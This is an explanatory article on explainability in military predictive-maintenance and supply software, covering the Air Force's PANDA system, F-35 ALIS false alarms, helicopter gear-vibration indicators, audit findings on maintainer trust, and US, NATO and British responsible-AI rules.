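# Explainability in AI decision support for military readiness and logistics

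## What readiness and logistics systems recommend

Explainability is the extent to which a person who receives a recommendation from software can find out how the software arrived at it. The issue arises in military maintenance and supply, where software forecasts which aircraft parts will fail, works out which spares a unit should take abroad, and proposes how to move stock between depots and bases. These programs are decision-support systems, which give a person predictions, options or recommendations and leave the decision to that person. A mechanic may have to remove a part that still works, or a supply sergeant may have to leave a spare behind, based on a calculation that neither of them made.

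### Readiness and the maintenance behind it

Readiness is the ability of units and their equipment to carry out assigned missions. The usual measure for aircraft is the mission-capable rate, which GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* defines as the percentage of total time in which aircraft can fly and perform at least one mission. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress.) Ten aircraft over a thirty-day month make 300 aircraft-days. If faults and missing parts make aircraft unavailable for 90 of those, the rate is 70 per cent. The measure is lenient because an aircraft that can perform only one of its missions counts the same as one that can perform them all.

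Even so, the US services seldom reach their own goals. GAO looked at 46 types of aircraft over fiscal years 2011 to 2019 and found that three met their goal in most years and 24 never did. More recent figures show no obvious improvement. In *Military Readiness*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Maurer (2026) reported that the C-130J transport met its goal in one of the ten years to 2024, and the CH-47F helicopter in none. Rates have also fallen since 2015 for 16 of 18 Army and Marine Corps ground vehicles, according to Shephard Media's *GAO highlights the need for more commercial data and availability improvements*. Maurer listed a shortage of trained maintainers among the causes. Better forecasts can't fix that shortage, but they can save the existing maintainers some unnecessary work.

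The US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining weapon systems. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) compares three approaches to maintenance using the example of a tyre. Under reactive maintenance, the crew drives until the tyre bursts, which may happen at speed and may also wreck the suspension. Under preventive maintenance, the crew replaces the tyre every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Under predictive maintenance, the crew repairs or replaces a part before it breaks because data forecast its failure, so the tyre is replaced neither too early nor too late. A single vehicle or aircraft may use all three approaches for different components. The department's strategy of scheduling work based on evidence of a part's condition, including forecasts, is called condition-based maintenance plus (CBM+).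 CBM+ does not always require artificial intelligence.

### Three kinds of recommendation

The simplest recommendation is to replace a particular part now. Fairchild Air Force Base, which flies KC-135 refuelling tankers, began with parts that broke more often than normal, and its maintainers found roughly 54 items to replace across a fleet of 44 aircraft. They hoped that replacing parts on a schedule would prevent unplanned groundings.

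A second kind covers which spares a unit should deploy with. US Air Force flying units travel with a readiness spares package, a kit of parts meant to last 30 days without resupply. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024) notes that too large a kit wastes money and too small a one can threaten the mission. *Readiness Spares Package Deployment* (2023), an Air Combat Command handbook for supply staff, describes the process. The unit submits its flying plan, which gives the number of aircraft, the number and length of sorties, and the period they cover. A computation then recommends a quantity for every item. In the handbook's example, it recommends four of one item, but a check of the supply system shows that a kit already at the destination has an authorised level of three, so the unit takes one and leaves three at home. The recommendation of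 four was correct for the flying plan but did not account for the kit at the destination, so someone had to know to check for it.

The third kind of recommendation is to move particular supplies by a particular route. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, explains that the spares software already makes part of this decision when it selects the parts to send from each depot to each base. A full movement plan adds the vehicle, the road or sea lane and the timing. Any errors in the forecast carry over into the plan. The Air Force wants to use failure predictions for what it calls push logistics, which means sending parts forward before anyone has asked for them, so a mistaken prediction would send the wrong parts.

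### PANDA, from data to alert

The best-documented system of this family is PANDA, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant. The Air Force's Rapid Sustainment Office, which looks for technology to keep aircraft flying, developed it with the software company C3 AI, a partner since 2020. The first version appeared in 2021, and in 2023 the Air Force made PANDA its system of record, or official tool, for CBM+. C3 AI (2025) announced in May 2025 that the Air Force had raised the ceiling on its contract, which runs to October 2029, from $100 million to $450 million. The ceiling limits how much the Air Force may order. Days later, C3 AI (2025) announced the first order under the new ceiling, for $13 million.

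PANDA combines maintenance histories, supply records, flight logs and readings from sensors on the aircraft. Lt. Col. Michael Lasher of the Rapid Sustainment Office told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force selects AI-enabled predictive maintenance program as system of record* (2023), that maintainers used to look at maintenance data, engineers at engineering data and supply staff at supply data. PANDA analyses the combined data with two quite different kinds of model, listed on the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA* page as enhanced reliability-centred maintenance and sensor-based algorithms.

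The first kind analyses failure history. C3 AI's *Improving U.S. Air Force Mission Capability with AI* describes the steps. Much of the record is free text that mechanics typed after repairs, so language-processing models extract from those notes what the mechanic did to which component. The system uses the resulting times to failure to set a useful-life threshold for each part, the number of flying hours after which maintainers should replace it. Suppose the threshold for a pump is 1,200 hours and the pump on one aircraft has flown 1,150. PANDA would list it as nearly due, and supply planners would see upcoming demand for a pump. The method does not account for the condition of individual pumps, which may wear out at 700 hours or last for 2,000.

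The Air Force used failure history first, partly because old aircraft provided little other data. The KC-135 dates from the mid-1950s and has few onboard diagnostics, as an Air Force official pointed out in Federal News Network's *Air Force has high hopes AI can boost aircraft readiness*. The B-1 bomber, which has sensors throughout, became the first aircraft in PANDA's sensor programme in September 2022.

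Sensor-based algorithms monitor individual aircraft for degradation. C3 AI's *Enterprise AI for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2023) calls the central technique a virtual sensor, a model that predicts one sensor's reading from the readings of the sensors around it. The developers train the model only on data from healthy systems, so it predicts healthy values. A persistent gap *x* − *x̂* between the measured value *x* and the predicted value *x̂* suggests that something has begun to degrade. A virtual sensor can therefore flag a temperature that is within fixed limits but too high given the aircraft's other readings at that moment.

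For the B-1, the company processed data from 5,000 sorties, about 75 billion rows. Its developers masked out stretches where they suspected degradation, trained thousands of slightly different models and kept the best, then added further models to determine when a gap should trigger an alert. This produced 29 models covering 11 ways B-1 systems fail. The masking matters because any degraded stretch left in the data becomes part of the models' baseline for healthy operation.

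Alerts either report a symptom at system level, such as a temperature that is too high, or identify a suspected cause at component level, such as a faulty modulating valve. Component-level alerts are far more useful to the mechanic doing the repair. Each alert comes with an evidence package, which engineers in the office responsible for that type of aircraft examine to judge whether the degradation is real. Maintenance managers at the major commands also use the application. The replacement forecasts go to supply analysts, who order the parts, and to maintainers, who check the recommendation against the aircraft. Commanders use the results to choose which aircraft to send.

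C3 AI reports 92 per cent accuracy for the alerts that someone scored, which excludes failures that occurred without an alert. Lasher told DefenseScoop that in one B-1 case, unscheduled breaks disappeared and unscheduled maintenance hours on the aircraft systems concerned fell by 51 per cent. These results are encouraging, but they come from the people who built and run the system and cover the aircraft they chose to start with.

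### Why the reasons may be out of sight

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. The useful-life rule is nearly interpretable, since anyone can compare 1,150 hours with 1,200. But the 1,200 figure is based on language models' readings of old repair notes, so a mechanic who doubts it has to examine how the models produced those readings, which is much harder to follow.

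An opaque model, or "black box", is a model that a person cannot follow from input to output, because it is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. PANDA's sensor pipeline includes autoencoders and transformers, which are neural networks whose outputs depend on many learned weights. A chart can show an engineer that the measured temperature diverged from the predicted temperature on the last three flights, but not why the network made that prediction. A post-hoc explanation tries to show why, using a separate method after the model has produced its output.

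Traceability, as distinct from explainability, is the ability to follow a recommendation back to its data, model version, assumptions and approvals. An engineer might trace an alert to the exact sortie and software release and still not know why the model raised it. A rule can also be easy to read even though nobody can find its source data.

Complexity and commercial secrecy both make systems opaque, but they need different remedies, and secrecy is a matter of contracts. Roza (2026) recounts in *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a 'revolution' in aircraft maintenance* that the Air Force did not buy access to detailed system data with the C-130J because it believed the aircraft could more or less diagnose itself. Maintainers got something like a car's "check engine" light. They resorted to what they call swaptronics, replacing the most likely part, often at a cost of tens of thousands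 of dollars, and then the next if the fault persisted. Access to the data would not have resolved every fault, since the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, could not predict some of the errors either. C3 AI says that the Air Force also lacked data rights in its older predictive tools, and that this hindered trust and adoption.

Military secrecy limits who can see these systems and the data behind their recommendations. A PANDA account requires a sponsor who can vouch for the applicant's "need to know". Units that request a spares computation must send their flying plan over the department's classified network, so a supply clerk without access to that network may see the resulting parts list but not the assumptions behind it. Methods for explaining neural networks can't solve this access problem, just as full clearance wouldn't help an engineer understand a transformer model.

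### How far use has got by late 2026

The Air Force uses PANDA for 3,110 of its more than 5,400 aircraft, across 16 types, and the system has over 800 active users by C3 AI's count. Hardin reports in *Rapid Sustainment Office’s Condition Based Maintenance Plus artificial intelligence toolkit* that PANDA produces over 30,000 recommendations and alerts, but does not say over what period. By 2023, only the B-1, C-5 and KC-135 had sensor models. According to GovConWire's *Air Force Awards $450M Contract Modification to C3 AI*, the enlarged contract could also serve the C-17 and C-130J.

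In summer 2026, however, Air Force officials told a conference in Dayton, Ohio, that most of their AI efforts in maintenance and sustainment were still experiments or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment*. Brig. Gen. William Ottati, who oversees the purchase of transport and tanker aircraft, said the service had made a start with AI but needed to go further. The F-16 office was experimenting with tools to identify the parts most likely to ground the jet, and the B-52 office expected to start using AI in maintenance within a year.

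The two accounts are compatible because PANDA is one fielded product, and many separate offices are looking to buy others. The aircraft types on PANDA's list also do not have forecasts for all their parts. In 2022, GAO described the Air Force's effort as covering a small number of components on each system. As of January 2026, GAO still listed as open its recommendation that the Air Force set measurable goals for predictive maintenance.

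Predictive maintenance is further along for engines. McDonald reported in *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts* that John Sneden, the Air Force's propulsion chief, told reporters in July that his office uses reliability-centred software on the J85, T56 and F100 engines. DefenseScoop, however, understood that the F100 would be added soon. In October, StandardAero won an award to apply its own predictive tools to the F100-220, according to Singsit (2026) in *StandardAero wins USAF predictive maintenance deal for F100-220 engines*.

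Some of this work starts with maintainers. Those on the C-130 responded to swaptronics by helping to build their own system, AMATS, which analyses fault data to find the root cause of a failure and forecast the next one. Roza credits it with $180 million in savings so far. The Army also has an AI maintenance tool, which Nicholaus Saacks presented in Federal News Network's *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance* (2026) as a way to reduce soldiers' mental and administrative work. At the top of the department, a tool named Monument estimates which parts would improve readiness most for the money, Luckenbaugh reported in May in *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (2026).

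### How an error can kill

A part that fails in flight can endanger the crew, which is the most obvious reason to want forecasts and to worry about bad ones. Army officials told GAO that sensors on an AH-64 Apache helicopter detected a malfunction in the nose gearbox, which might have failed within a few hours. The responsible commander said the warning may have saved two lives. The Navy and Marine Corps estimate that they avoided 29 emergency landings of H-1 helicopters by replacing faulty components, including cracked or contaminated bearings, before they failed. The Navy also credits a predictive tool with reducing episodes of oxygen deprivation or cabin pressure loss among crews of F/A-18s and related aircraft by about 80 per cent.

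These are the services' own estimates, and they are hard to check because the accidents did not happen. Still, it is clear enough how monitoring software could prevent an accident, and how it could contribute to one. If the Apache's software had classed those readings as normal and the crew had trusted it, they would have taken off with the same gearbox. A false alarm is less dramatic, but it takes a sound aircraft out of service and may use up a spare that another aircraft needs.

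Supply errors cause harm less directly. The C-130J carries cargo and flies medical missions. If the spares calculation leaves out a valve that then fails at a remote airstrip, the aircraft has to wait for the part, which delays the patients it was due to collect.

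## Why maintainers and commanders resist predictions they cannot check

Suppose a mechanic receives an alert predicting that a working fuel pump will fail. The manual does not call for its removal, the last crew reported no trouble, and a ground test finds nothing. The mechanic can use an afternoon and a scarce spare to replace the pump, or leave it in and let the aircraft fly. Either choice is hard to defend when the only evidence is a software output that the mechanic can't recalculate. An Air Force official told DefenseScoop that the sensor, maintenance and supply records behind such forecasts add up to "too much for the human mind". The Air Force needs the software because there is so much data, which also prevents anyone on the flight line from checking the output by hand.

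Maintainers and commanders hesitate to act on these forecasts because wrongly acting on one and wrongly ignoring one have very different consequences, somebody has to sign for the result, and many maintainers have seen earlier alarms turn out false.

### Unequal costs of error

In December 2016, a rotor component called a strap pack failed on an AH-64D Apache helicopter, and the Army lost the aircraft and two crew members, according to *AH-64E Apache* from DOT&E, the Defense Department's office for operational testing. On the newer AH-64E, an internal failure in some main transmissions can cut off tail rotor thrust and electrical power, according to Defense One's *Army probes Apache transmission problem as service rushes to ditch older helicopters* (2026). Removing a sound part does far less harm than either failure, although it gives mechanics one more chance to reassemble something wrongly.

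This difference in consequences favours caution, but the cautious choice depends on the recommendation. A wrong recommendation to remove a part early wastes the part, while a wrong recommendation to leave it in past its usual interval may lead to a failure in flight. Officials from the four services told GAO that units must not set aside safety-critical preventive maintenance, and that anyone who extends an interval must be sure of the analysis. The services have changed the intervals for some aircraft components and left others alone, sometimes out of caution and sometimes, officials admitted, out of discomfort with changing old habits. In 2018, an Army unit in Hawaii adjusted routine tasks such as oil changes on its trucks and saved 6,100 hours of labour in a year. A late oil change on a truck is unlikely to kill anyone, so the unit needed much less proof than it would for a rotor part.

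For supply planners, a missing spare usually does more harm than a surplus one. A planner who can't see why the software recommended two valves therefore has good reason to pack three, as long as no other unit runs short.

### Signing for the result

Somebody has to declare an aircraft safe to fly, and software can't be held responsible if it isn't. Miller, Holley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance*, argue that business decisions made with AI must never override that safety decision. In their online survey of 102 civil aviation maintenance staff, run from June 2025 to February 2026, about 37 per cent trusted AI to assist with maintenance tasks and 42 per cent were neutral. About 95 per cent thought it at least somewhat important to understand how AI systems reach decisions, and 96 per cent thought the same about being able to override them.

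The last two figures are less decisive than they sound, since few people would tell a survey that understanding is unimportant. The strength of the answers is more informative, with 64 per cent calling the power to override extremely important and 55 per cent saying the same of understanding. The respondents are civilians, and a third are managers, but the result suggests that people responsible for an aircraft want authority over the decision at least as much as they want to understand the model.

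An alert can also change who gets the blame. If a pump fails without warning, nobody will ask why the mechanic left it in, but if it fails after an alert, there is a record that the mechanic was warned and did nothing. The alert adds to the mechanic's responsibility without necessarily providing any grounds for a decision, so the mechanic may resent it even when it is correct.

Commanders of F-35 squadrons have had to decide whether to fly aircraft that software has flagged as unfit to fly. The aircraft's logistics system, ALIS (the Autonomic Logistics Information System), keeps an electronic record for each part and signals that an aircraft should not fly if a record is wrong or missing. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2020) reports that users at all five sites auditors visited described such signals on aircraft whose parts they knew were correctly installed. Squadron leaders sometimes accepted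 the risk and flew anyway. Acquisition Talk's *F-35’s ALIS software updates, indecision, culture clash* (2020) quotes GAO's fuller audit on one site, where users had up to 400 record problems a week and leaders commonly flew aircraft with more than 20 faulty records.

Those leaders could overrule ALIS with some confidence because they knew a record was missing and a maintainer could inspect the part. Maintainers cannot check a forecast that a working gearbox will fail within twenty flying hours in the same way, unless the alert also identifies the suspected damage and where to find it. But routinely overruling alerts is also dangerous, because a leader who has flown safely with twenty faulty records may not notice when the twenty-first concerns an unsafe part.

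### Alarms that turned out false

The Army learned about false alarms long before it had neural networks. By about 2010 it had fitted vibration monitors to roughly 1,000 helicopters, and one of its main indicators of gear damage was a number called FM4. Antolick, Branning and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Gear Condition Indicator Performance on Rotorcraft Fleet*, explain the calculation. Software averages the vibration signal over many turns of the shaft and filters out the frequencies that a healthy gear produces. It then measures how spiky the remaining signal *d* is:

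FM4 = mean of (*d* − *d̄*)⁴ ÷ [mean of (*d* − *d̄*)²]²

Here *d̄* is the average of *d*. Random noise gives an FM4 of about 3. One damaged tooth produces a spike each time it comes round, which should push FM4 past an alarm threshold of between 5 and 7. As the damage spreads, the whole signal grows stronger, which raises the denominator and brings FM4 down again, so a badly worn gear can look healthier than a slightly damaged one.

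In service, FM4 raised very many false alarms on both the Apache and the Black Hawk. Engineers took gearboxes apart and traced some of these alarms to unusual patterns of contact between gear teeth, which they judged harmless. Antolick and colleagues tried four versions of the formula on 96 known false alarms, and the best version still raised 66. FM4 also missed real damage. The Army had enough data to test eleven of twelve Apache nose gearboxes with confirmed damage, and the standard version responded to two of the eleven.

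A much simpler measure, the sideband index, averages the strength of the vibration at two frequencies on either side of the one at which the gear teeth mesh. It responded to eleven of the twelve gearboxes. That comparison covered only damaged gears, so it can't show how often the index would raise a false alarm on sound ones.

Antolick and colleagues noted that false alarms reduced crews' trust in the monitors. The crews had good reason to trust them less. An engineer could follow every step of FM4, but publishing the formula would not have made its alarms more accurate.

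F-35 maintainers had a similar complaint. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said* reports that, years before GAO's audit, Representative Michael Turner told a congressional hearing that maintainers at Eglin Air Force Base had put ALIS's false-positive rate at 80 per cent. The figure is second-hand and has no stated method, but the Navy's acquisition chief, Sean Stackley, called false positives a "very real concern".

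The Navy has the most useful evidence on how to regain users' trust. When it first tried predictive maintenance aboard the destroyer USS Mason, the crew did not act on the prompts. Officials told GAO that several problems had made the sailors sceptical, including incorrect algorithms, so their refusal looks sensible in hindsight. For a second trial on the same ship, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts. GAO gives no figures, and because the Navy made both changes at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better predictions and how much from better understanding.

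### What 54 alerts are worth

Even a good model can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 parts of one type and 5 are about to fail. A model that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag about 54 parts on average, and about 50 of them will be false alarms.

| | About to fail | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 49.75 | 54.25 |
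| Not flagged | 0.5 | 945.25 | 945.75 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The chance that a flagged part is about to fail is 4.5 ÷ 54.25, or about 8.3 per cent. Maintainers who obey every alert will remove about 50 sound parts to catch four or five bad ones. The alert is still informative, because it raises the estimated chance of failure from 0.5 per cent to 8.3 per cent. If 50 of the 1,000 parts were about to fail, about half of the same model's alerts would be correct.

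Fielded systems may do much better. GAO reports that one airline claims more than 95 per cent of its predictive prompts are valid, and C3 AI reported 92 per cent for scored PANDA alerts. To reach 95 per cent in the example, the model would have to flag only about one sound part in 4,200, instead of one in 20. This is possible for a fault with a distinctive signature, but anyone quoting such a figure should also say how rare the failure is and who decided which prompts were valid.

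A mechanic who handles one of these alerts a month would wait an average of a year for a correct one, and would have about a one in three chance of seeing none in the first year. Even a correct alert may look like a mistake, because the mechanic replaces a pump that still works. Unless somebody takes the old pump apart and reports back, the mechanic never learns that it was about to fail.

It may still be right to act. Let *C* be the cost of removing and replacing a part, *F* the cost of letting it fail, and *p* the chance that a flagged part is about to fail. Removal is worthwhile on average when *p* × *F* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

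*p* > *C* ÷ *F*.

With *p* at 8.3 per cent, replacing a flagged part is worthwhile only if a failure costs at least twelve times as much as removal. Suppose removal costs $10,000 and a failure in flight costs $5 million. Replacing all the flagged parts costs about $540,000, while leaving them in costs $22.5 million on average. The maintainers should replace them all, even though most are sound. Now suppose the part runs a cabin heater, and a failure costs $30,000 in repairs and delay. Leaving the flagged parts in then costs only $135,000 on average, so the maintainers should ignore the alerts, even though the model is as accurate as before.

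The sums leave out a good deal. If a mechanic uses the last spare on a sound part, *C* also includes the grounding of the next aircraft that needs one. A commander in wartime may accept a risk that would be indefensible on a training flight. And few mechanics know *p* for the alert in front of them, although a simple record of how many past alerts proved correct would give them an estimate without explaining anything about the model. (Whether such a record could replace an explanation altogether is a matter of dispute.)

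An explanation is useful when it helps people tell correct alerts from false ones. Suppose each alert shows which sensor reading caused it, and mechanics can trace 40 of the 50 false alarms to loose connectors or newly replaced sensors. Dismissing those 40 leaves about 14 alerts, of which 32 per cent are right, and saves $400,000 in needless removals. But a plausible, wrong explanation could lead mechanics to dismiss a genuine alert. If each failure costs $5 million, one such mistake in every twelve or so batches would cancel the savings.

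Explanations can also allow a cheaper response. If the alert identifies a suspected crack in a particular bearing, the mechanic may be able to inspect the bearing instead of replacing the whole assembly. At $500 each, 54 inspections would cost $27,000, plus the cost of replacing the few parts found to be bad. This works only if the inspection can detect the damage, which it may not do at an early stage. Experiments are needed to test whether mechanics would use explanations in these ways.

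### What the auditors found in 2022

The US Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense’s Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) was originally meant to determine whether selected programmes had met their goals for cost and availability. The auditors dropped that question during planning because there was too little to assess. They counted predictive maintenance as fully implemented only where a service regularly used forecasts to decide when to replace parts, and did not count tests or pilot projects. No weapon system met that standard, although the department had issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002.

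Officials described a maintenance culture built around waiting for things to break. An Air Force official said it was difficult to move from "fly to fail" to "fly to forecast", and that maintainers were not always comfortable replacing a working part based solely on computer data. Army officials reported the same reluctance. Air Force officials told the DoD Inspector General that maintainers need to understand why the removal thresholds are set where they are. This request is narrower than asking to see inside the model. A threshold reflects a choice about how many working parts to replace for each failure avoided, and an official can explain that choice in a few sentences even when the model is a neural network.

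The Inspector General also found that the department had no universal supply code for parts removed because of a forecast. A depot technician who received such a pump would find it working, with no obvious sign that it might soon fail. Without a common code, it is also harder to collect these parts, examine them and count how many forecasts were right. Officials agreed to create a code and expected to finish by December 2022. They accepted eleven of the audit's twelve recommendations. The Navy rejected the other, on tailored training, because it considered its existing courses sufficient.

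GAO published its own audit that December. Its staff visited or interviewed units including an Army infantry division, a helicopter brigade, and Air Force tanker and bomber wings. They left out the F-35 because they had covered it elsewhere. Officials from all four services told GAO that maintainers sometimes hesitated to act on predictions because they doubted them. Overworked staff were also reluctant to repair something that had not yet broken, or to change a preventive schedule without knowing why. Staff at one site complained that documenting predictive work separately took time from more urgent jobs.

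The services also reported successes. The Army credited predictive maintenance with avoiding four serious aircraft accidents, and cited the early warning about the Apache's nose gearbox. The Marine Corps reported that downtime for its amphibious assault vehicles fell by 32 per cent over 18 months, and maintenance hours by 69 per cent. On a B-1 bomber, a contractor used predictive analysis to find a shorted wire that mechanics could not locate.

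Some of these cases are persuasive individually, such as the one in which somebody found the shorted wire. The totals are much weaker evidence. Air Force officials claimed to have avoided $1.2 million in costs by eliminating 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance on eight C-5 transports, or about $14,000 an hour, which presumably includes much more than labour. The Apache warning is a single success on the same type of gearbox for which FM4 had missed nine of eleven damaged examples. A list of successes also leaves out the sound parts that units removed and the failures that no model predicted, and both are needed for a table like the one above.

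Army aviation officials told GAO they could vouch for the benefits of predictive maintenance, but had neither a specific metric nor enough historical data to show that it had improved readiness. The Air Force had no dedicated metric either. The Navy had gone furthest, with targets for reducing reactive maintenance to 20 per cent of the work on the F/A-18 and 38 per cent on one class of destroyer, but it still lacked a repeatable plan for evaluating the results.

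GAO made 16 recommendations, and its latest entries, from January 2026, list nine as carried out and seven as open. All four services now have a body in charge of predictive maintenance. Six of the recommendations remain open because the Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps have not yet shown GAO that they each have a plan with measurable goals and a procedure for monitoring results. The seventh asks for a Marine Corps implementation plan. The Army said that its metrics might be ready in 2027. The Air Force had expected to finish its metrics by December 2025 and its monitoring procedures by June 2026, but had sent GAO no update by January.

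The Navy has completed both tasks for its own ships and aircraft, and since April 2025 has had guidance for reporting the results every year. Its measures include maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures. These can show whether unplanned work is falling, but a mechanic would still not know how many alerts had been right.

The lack of measurement affects buyers as well as maintainers. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in August that Air Force offices often find a use for AI easily but have more trouble identifying which product works. When maintainers ask for proof before removing a working part, most of the services have not yet collected it.

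### Missing parts and overworked mechanics

Maintainers sometimes trust an alert but can't act on it because they can't get a replacement part. The Air Force chose certain KC-135 components for predictive maintenance because it had plenty of spares for them. GAO found that three years later the spares had run out. Units also normally have to hand in a broken part to get a new one, so the Air Force and Navy had to arrange exceptions for parts that were still working.

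*Neglect With the Old, In With the New* (Schwartz, Dawoodani and Di Stasio, 2026) cites an estimate that the Air Force has no funding for $8.9 billion of spare parts it needs. It also reports that the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys many of the department's parts, forecasts demand with only about 60 per cent accuracy. Better failure predictions might eventually improve that accuracy, but at first they tend to make shortages worse, because units ask for new parts before the old ones have failed and gone back for repair.

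Maintainers are also in short supply. The four services lost about 29,000 uniformed maintainers between 2007 and 2021. In its March 2026 testimony, GAO reported that only two technicians had the training for one type of B-2 bomber maintenance. In a GAO survey of executive officers on Navy ships, 63 per cent of those who responded found it moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs at sea with the sailors they had. Predictive maintenance should reduce the workload in the long run, but in the short run it adds training, record-keeping and jobs on equipment that still works.

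Each obstacle needs a different remedy. Explanations may help a mechanic who doubts an accurate alert. If the alerts are usually wrong, the developers have to fix the model, as the Navy did on the USS Mason. Fixing shortages of spare parts and maintainers takes money and recruits. Neither of the 2022 audits counts how many prompts maintainers declined for each reason, so the share of resistance that comes from opacity is unknown. Units could easily find out by having mechanics record why they left a flagged part in place: no spare, no time, no fault found on inspection, or no reason to believe the alert.

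## What defence rules require

Most public argument about military AI concerns weapons, but several US, British and NATO rules are broad enough to cover maintenance and supply software. They generally require documented methods, auditable data, testing, and staff who understand the systems they use. None of them clearly requires a program to explain every output, so a mechanic who gets an unexplained alert about a working fuel pump may not be entitled to a reason.

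### The 2020 principles and the pathway

In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five principles for its AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable (Lopez, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, 2020). No other military had done this, according to *Responsible AI*, a page from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

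The principle most relevant to explainability is "traceable". It requires the department to develop and deploy AI so that relevant personnel have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". An auditor could use this wording to find out which repair records the developers used to train a model. But because the wording concerns how people build and run the system, a mechanic would have a much weaker case for demanding to know why the model flagged one pump and not the pump on the next aircraft.

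The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, drafted the principles in 2019, and GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* describes the final list as almost identical to the draft. One small change is important for maintainers, because the draft required "technical experts" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, while the final text requires it of "relevant personnel", which could include a mechanic or a squadron commander. Neither text specifies how much understanding is appropriate for each role.

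Two of the other principles bear on a parts forecast. The "Reliable" principle requires a system to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life, so a model tested on the B-1 needs new tests before anyone relies on it for the C-5. The "Responsible" principle keeps people answerable for how they use AI, so whoever signs for the aircraft can't blame the software. The principles apply to both combat and non-combat uses, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*.

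Mobility Engineering Tech's *DOD Plans for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a May 2021 memo in which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, reaffirmed these general principles and set out six tenets for putting them into practice. One tenet, warfighter trust, covers training and a testing framework with real-time monitoring, user feedback and measures of an algorithm's confidence. A confidence measure would help a mechanic decide whether to act on an alert, but it wouldn't identify what was wrong with the pump.

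The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) counts 64 lines of effort, which the pathway divides among the department's offices. The CDAO provides guidance, and the services and agencies do most of the work and find the staff for it. The Department of the Air Force, which owns PANDA, summarises the pathway on its AI policy page.

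GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools for recognising targets and supporting tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, gives one reason in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026): "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". A department instruction would carry more weight. The ten projects are a small sample of the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February 2026, and some were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how well maintenance software complies.

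### Separate rules for weapons and maintenance

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designers to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. This is stronger than the 2020 wording, which does not mention explaining. The directive applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover a parts forecast, even when a wrong forecast could cause an aircraft to crash.

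DoD Instruction 4151.22, which the department reissued in August 2020, governs condition-based maintenance plus (CBM+). It directs the military departments to use CBM+ for new equipment, and for existing equipment where this is feasible and worthwhile. Under the instruction, engineers should use reliability-centred maintenance to establish what counts as evidence that equipment needs work.

Reliability-centred maintenance is a structured analysis that produces a written reason for each maintenance task. Engineers list what a component has to do, how it can fail and what would cause each failure. They then work out the consequences, choose a task that would predict or prevent the failure, and decide what to do if no such task exists. For a fuel pump, they might record that worn bearings reduce the flow, that low flow can shut down an engine, and that a rise in vibration usually gives 50 flying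 hours' warning. A vibration check every 25 flying hours would make sense, because at least one check should fall within the warning period.

An analysis like this explains why a removal threshold is where it is, a question Air Force maintainers raised with the Inspector General. It explains why a vibration check exists, but not why a neural network flagged a particular pump. The instruction does not separately require software to justify an individual forecast. It dates from a time when most such forecasts came from thresholds and failure histories that an engineer could examine directly.

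### NATO, Britain and the 2023 declaration

NATO included "explainability and traceability" among the six principles of responsible use in its AI strategy of October 2021, and kept that principle when it revised the strategy in 2024. The principle sets a modest standard, that AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of reviews and of checks by NATO or individual countries. The six principles cover AI that NATO and its members develop or consider deploying for defence, including logistics. They are a political commitment that each member decides how to carry out. A German depot and an American one could therefore both claim to comply while giving their staff quite different amounts of information about a shared spares forecast.

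Britain's rule, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, is more demanding. The Ministry of Defence published this directive in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout defence, including office and support systems, and binds the ministry's own staff and, through contracts, its suppliers. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. The directive implements the ministry's 2022 ethical principles, one of which is that relevant people must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems *and their outputs*. Designers must build in ways for them to do this.

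The British rule comes closer than the others to a right to an explanation because it includes the words "and their outputs". A British engineer who could describe how a failure model works in general but could not interpret its latest alert would have grounds for complaint. However, the word "appropriately" is open to interpretation. A project team might decide that a maintainer understands an alert well enough if it comes with the suspected fault and the model's past accuracy, and that only the engineers need a sensor-by-sensor account. That may well be a sensible division, but the rule does not specify it, so the team has to make and defend it.

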